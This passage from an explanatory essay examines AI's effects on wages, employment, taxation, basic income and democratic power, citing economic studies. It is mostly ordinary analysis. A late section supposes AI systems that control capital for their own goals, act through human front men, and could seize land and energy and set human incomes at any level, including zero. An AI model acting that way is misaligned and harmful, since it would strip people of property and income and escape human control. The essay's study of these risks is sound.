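| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Education | −9 | −19 to +1 |
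| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Education matters most, but it is the hardest to interpret. Allowing for education correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the skills that degrees teach. The last row is therefore compatible both with AI having no effect and with an effect as large as the first row suggests.

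Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a large national government survey (about 2 points) than in ADP's records (13 points). The figures from the two sources are close for finance, information and professional services, but not for health, education and public administration. ADP's sample consists mostly of larger companies, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at smaller ones.

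The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment among workers of all ages. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change began before companies widely used AI. This doesn't contradict the ADP results, since an effect confined to beginners would barely show up in data on all workers. Brynjolfsson told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story". That seems fair, although AI's part could still be small.

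### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have an explanation for why AI's abilities have grown so much faster than its economic effects. They call AI a "normal technology", by which they don't mean a minor one. They compare its importance to that of the Industrial Revolution, but expect the change to take decades because it has to pass through four stages. Narayanan illustrates them in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology* with examples from programming:

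1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products, such as an editor that writes code.
3. Early adopters use the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
4. Organisations and habits adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made just for them.

AI companies control the first stage and much of the second. The last two depend on customers, managers, regulators and courts. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century often just put one where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

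If the four stages take one, one, three and five years, a new ability needs ten years to have its full effect. Making the invention stage ten times faster would shorten the total only to about nine years. So METR's time horizon could keep growing tenfold a year while productivity growth stayed near 2%.

According to O'Reilly, Narayanan argued in 2025 that even recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual pattern. But in July 2026 Narayanan said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave self-improving AI as a possible cause. That makes his framework mainly a claim about AI so far, and a weaker guide to the human-level systems in the argument about wages. Either way, he expects people's jobs to change radically.

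### Would digital workers spread faster?

One reply is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Nearly half of American workers now use it. In 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that about 40% of working-age Americans had used generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, twice the share that had used the internet at the same stage.

But these figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day. In mid-2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users chose a reasoning model on a given day, even though those models were much better at hard problems. O'Reilly cites these low shares as evidence that people's habits are the real bottleneck. Soon afterwards, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and within days the shares rose to 7% of free users and 24% of paying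 users. At least some of the delay came from the product, which a company can change much faster than its customers' habits.

AI companies' revenue is better evidence, because customers rarely keep paying for something useless. Even after rapid growth in early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion, less than 0.2% of what American employees earn. But if AI does a job for a tenth of what a person would charge, that $30 billion buys work that would otherwise cost $300 billion, or nearly 2% of American pay.

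The most important reply is that companies might not need to reorganise to use a digital worker. An employer who hires a remote accountant provides an email address, some files and a manager, but doesn't redesign the firm. An AI system that could do the whole job could fill the same position. In the ten-year example, the total would fall to three years if companies could skip the final stage and adopt such systems in one year instead of three.

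No AI system can yet replace a whole worker. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI can't do any job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision, and tests built on paid work suggest the same. People have to fit today's AI into their own work, so its slow spread is only limited evidence of how quickly employers would adopt a system that could replace the whole person. Adopting such a system would still involve obstacles, since companies would have to trust it with confidential files and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

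New companies could also get around the slow reorganisation of old ones, because a start-up can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that don't. Researchers who follow the same set of established companies, as in the main ADP sample, would miss much of this.

### What to watch

These observations over the next few years would favour one side or the other:

| Measure | Favours slow spread | Favours rapid replacement |
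|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Grows about 2% a year | Grows more than 3% a year for several years |
| Jobs in exposed occupations | The gap for young workers stops growing | The gap reaches experienced workers, and layoffs rise |
| Labour share, without tariffs and similar taxes | Stays roughly level | Falls steadily, including outside technology companies |
| Companies' use of AI | Pays off only after years of reorganising | AI fills vacant posts with little change to the company |

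One good year for productivity would be weak evidence of an effect from AI, since productivity already grew 3.2% in 2024. A recession would also make AI's effect on jobs harder to identify, because companies stop hiring beginners in every recession. Comparing occupations that are exposed to AI with those that aren't helps separate the effects of AI from those of a recession, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* regularly publishes that comparison.

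Steady employment and pay support Narayanan and Kapoor only if AI can do the work. If AI agents still fail at most long office tasks in 2029, both sides would expect employment to be steady. But if agents have been completing such tasks reliably and cheaply for several years, and companies still employ as many people at similar pay, the case for slow diffusion would be very strong.

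## Would it matter if people lost their wages but kept ownership?

Premise 5 says that people whose work nobody needs lose income and bargaining power. They wouldn't have to lose both, because machines that do all the work still earn income for whoever owns them, and that could be everyone. Suppose output grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 50% to 2%, as it might if AI could do nearly every job:

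| Average per person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wages | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Income from capital | $50,000 | $980,000 |

Wages fall by 60%, while income from capital grows almost twentyfold. People are ten times richer on average, but most may be much poorer. If a tenth of the population earned all the remaining wages and another tenth owned all the capital, the other 80% would have no income of their own.

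On paper, a tax of about 3% on capital income would be enough to replace the lost wages, and a 10% tax would pay everyone $98,000 a year, almost double the old average wage. The harder questions are who owns the capital, whether governments could tax it, and whether they would keep sharing the money with people whose work they no longer needed.

### Who owns the capital

If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, American incomes would become about as unequal as American wealth is now, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after full automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. The essay puts the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly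 traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Even 0.75 is probably too low. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips or robots. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

In the past, this kind of inequality partly corrected itself. As owners accumulated machines, each machine earned less and the workers who used them earned more. Machines that need no workers would remove that correction, and differences in saving could then compound for generations. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half the return, the first will be about ten times as rich as the second after 50 years.

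Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and make their underused workers more productive. A tax on American companies might support every American, but it would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh unless Americans chose to share the revenue.

### Taxes, shares and basic income

Governments could try to protect wages by blocking automation, but that would be expensive. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption while unskilled households with little wealth consume less. In another, a tax that stops automation altogether protects the threatened workers but leaves total consumption 15% lower and the capital stock 39% smaller. Under the main proposals, therefore, machines take over the work and people share the proceeds.

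Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would start with taxes on consumption. These reach owners as well as workers, and a constant rate doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. If people in the example spent half of their income, a 10% tax would raise about $45,000 per person. Many countries could extend the value-added taxes they already have. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax robot cleaning and AI services, but only when households buy them, since taxing companies' use of them would discourage production.

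Growiec and colleagues expect consumption taxes to reduce inequality less than capital taxes would. In their model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of hardware, so a tax on AI tokens would end up achieving very little, while a tax on computers and robots would remain effective.

Capital is hard to tax because its owners can move it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its capital tax. If the holdings earn 5% a year and the investor puts all the earnings into the other country, the holdings there take almost a decade to double. If automation raises the return to 100%, they take less than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere. A high capital tax therefore needs an agreement among the main countries. They would have to reach it early, because a tax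 haven that attracted most of the world's new capital could soon become too powerful for the others to punish.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project in which governments auction permits to build computers and robots and pay out the revenue as a citizen's dividend. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits, because they would have to pay before they built anything.

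Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad, but land and other natural resources receive only about 5% of income, and a tax can't take more than that. In the example, the tax would raise at most $50,000 per person. That would more than replace the lost wages, but it wouldn't stop the gap between the largest fortunes and the rest from widening.

A basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, is a way to spend the money, not to raise it. Trials have generally found that it has little effect on how much people work, though no country has adopted one permanently. The payment would have to rise with capital income, because a fixed $30,000 would fall from 3% of average income in the example to less than 1% after twelve years of 10% growth.

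Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in companies instead, so the payments would grow automatically. People must not be able to sell these stakes, or the poorest would probably sell first and ownership would become concentrated again. A government could also hold shares for everyone in a state-owned investment fund, known as a sovereign wealth fund. Korinek and Lockwood compare such stakes to insurance, because they pay most if AI transforms the economy, when wages are lowest, and modestly if AI disappoints, when people still have their wages. The stakes are best bought early. A tenth of all capital would pay everyone $98,000 a year in the transformed economy, but by then it might cost nearly twenty times as much to buy.

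Owning shares in their own employer would help workers less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses companies that automate too much because each ignores the money its laid-off workers would have spent at other companies. By the paper's formula, giving workers all the profits removes only about 9% of the excess automation if there are ten companies and workers spend half of their profit share in the industry.

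Taxes on AI companies' profits might also raise too little at first to compensate displaced workers fully. In a model by Jackson and Kanik, a company with a monopoly on AI initially earns less than these workers lose, so the government must also tax the engineers and others whose pay has risen. Later, the profits alone are enough. Jackson and Kanik quote Amodei as saying in 2025 that sharing the gains will involve "taxes on people like me", and OpenAI has suggested relying more on taxes on capital. These statements are welcome, but it is easy to support a tax before anyone has set the rate.

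### Why institutions might stop serving people

All these proposals depend on governments wanting to help their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. People apply some of the pressure deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the rest comes from being needed. A government that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools. One that relies on human soldiers and police can't treat the population too badly, because the soldiers and police come from that population and may refuse orders. Companies need customers with money, and most customers get their money from work.

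AI could weaken all these ties without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. A company or ministry that replaces its staff with cheaper AI is acting sensibly. Companies and governments that hold back risk losing out to competitors or rival countries. Companies that profit can then lobby for laws that let them replace more people, and a government with automated police has less to fear from protests against those laws.

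Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment for a long time while doing little about relative disempowerment.

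Replacing lost wages with government payments could further weaken citizens' influence over the state. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes. If a government collected AI companies' profits and paid them out, its citizens would depend on it instead. It could, for instance, stop paying anyone who joined a banned demonstration. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve an economic problem by relying even more on the state, just as the state had less reason to listen to them.

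*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a good reason to doubt the scenarios as forecasts, but it doesn't address what would happen if AI could do nearly every job. A more serious weakness is that Kulveit and colleagues identify incentives without measuring how strong they are compared with habit, law and ordinary decency.

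### What countries with oil can teach

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a world of AI labour to countries that live on oil or minerals. Such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One reason is that rulers who can sell oil don't need an educated population to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI profits to have a stronger effect of the same kind. Unlike oil, AI and robots wouldn't need people to produce the income, and they wouldn't run out, so rulers would lose a reason to develop other industries.

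Research on the resource curse supports the weaker claim that resource wealth lets rulers neglect their people but doesn't force them to. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

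Norway shows that a democracy can share it without such a threat. The government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has built up a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. At a 4% return, that would pay every Norwegian about $12,000 a year. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, and the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden is cautious about whether other countries could copy it. Similarly, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

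This is encouraging for established democracies, which have more in common with Norway before oil than with Equatorial Guinea. But Norway is a mild test, because its government still taxes wages and needs people to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms. No government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its citizens' work. Other countries may also be unable to follow Oman's path, since Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts much easier to suppress. If a country isn't democratic when AI takes over most work, its people might then have little chance of making it democratic.

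Changes in a government's sources of revenue would give some warning. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching for OECD countries' revenue to start looking more like Saudi Arabia's.

### If AI systems own the capital

The scenarios so far assume that all the owners are people. Growiec and colleagues also describe a dual economy, in which AI systems control part of the world's capital and reinvest the income for their own purposes, while people do the same with the rest. Companies might hand over this control voluntarily because AI managers earn more for them. AI systems might also gain legal personhood or act through human front men.

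People's share of capital could then shrink to almost nothing without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, and their capital grows 3% a year because they spend most of what it earns. AI systems own the other 1%, which grows 20% a year. The AI systems would own half of all capital after 30 years and 99% after 60. People would by then be almost six times richer than at the start, and Growiec and colleagues think inequality among them might even fall, since the boom would be happening in the AI systems' economy.

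This fairly comfortable decline assumes that the AI systems respect human property rights. Both economies would need land, energy and minerals, so the AI systems would have a growing reason to take them, as well as growing power to do so. Growiec and colleagues write that if the AI systems did take them, they could set human incomes at any level, including zero. People with legal title to 1% of the world's capital would benefit little from it if no court could enforce their claim against whoever controlled the other 99%.

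Korinek and Lockwood go further and model an AI system that owns all the capital, while people live on a tax. Each year the government has to decide how much to take and how much to leave to grow:

people's income = τ × R × K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × R × K

Here *K* is the capital, τ is the tax rate, and *R* is what each unit of capital becomes in a year, after the AI system's spending on its own goals. Under the simplest assumptions, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%, however productive the AI system is. Suppose *K* is 100 and *R* is 1.2. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 in the first year, and their income then grows 15% a year. A 16.7% tax takes all the growth, so they receive 20 every year. After about ten years, the lower tax pays more per year. If people are less willing to wait, the best rate in a similar example is about 11%.

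The model assumes that the AI system pays the tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on corporate income tax, which already applies to owners that aren't human. But governments can enforce that tax by seizing a company's assets or jailing its directors. They would need comparable power over AI systems before those systems controlled most of the economy.

### Votes, owners and laws

The most natural reply to these fears is that people would still have the vote. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews political theories that predict displaced workers will demand more public spending and support parties that favour redistribution. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as democracy lasts, the shift from wages to capital should make redistribution easier, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and people tend to see income from inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.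 Pensioners already receive large sums from governments that don't need their work, partly because they vote. But pensioners also worked for decades, and most younger voters expect to become pensioners.

Governments have adapted to economic upheavals before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites as examples the welfare state of the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax of the early twentieth and the later spread of value-added tax, and notes that such changes sometimes came late. The delays mattered less then because workers could still strike.

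Some scholars think democracy spread because industrial workers gained economic power and could easily organise, which suggests that it might fade once they lose that power. Trammell and Patel answer that the power to destroy can also give people a say, and might stay widespread even when the power to produce does not. They hope societies will find a safe form of that power, much as people who gave up physical work started going to the gym. This is the least convincing part of their essay, because any government would try to keep engineered viruses away from angry citizens, and most citizens would want it to.

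Another reply is that the owners of AI are people too. Amadori and colleagues describe experts who expect people to stay in the economy as owners and consumers. These experts may be right, since shareholders don't have to work to vote out a board. But that vote protects shareholders only while they understand what AI managers do on their behalf. Everyone else would need to acquire shares first, and may have limited time to do so. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrial economies, technology that lowered the labour share would at first raise wages. Workers could use the higher wages to buy shares. If wages later collapse, as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, workers who haven't bought shares will have little left to buy them with.

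Laws could also bind a government that no longer needs its citizens' work. Courts already protect small shareholders and savers who have little economic power, and a constitution could guarantee everyone a share of capital income. A stake in a person's own name would probably be safer than a yearly payment, because Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. But a constitution depends on the people who enforce it, so these guarantees would be safer if human judges, police and soldiers could still refuse an illegal order. Citizens have the best chance of winning such guarantees while they can still go on strike.
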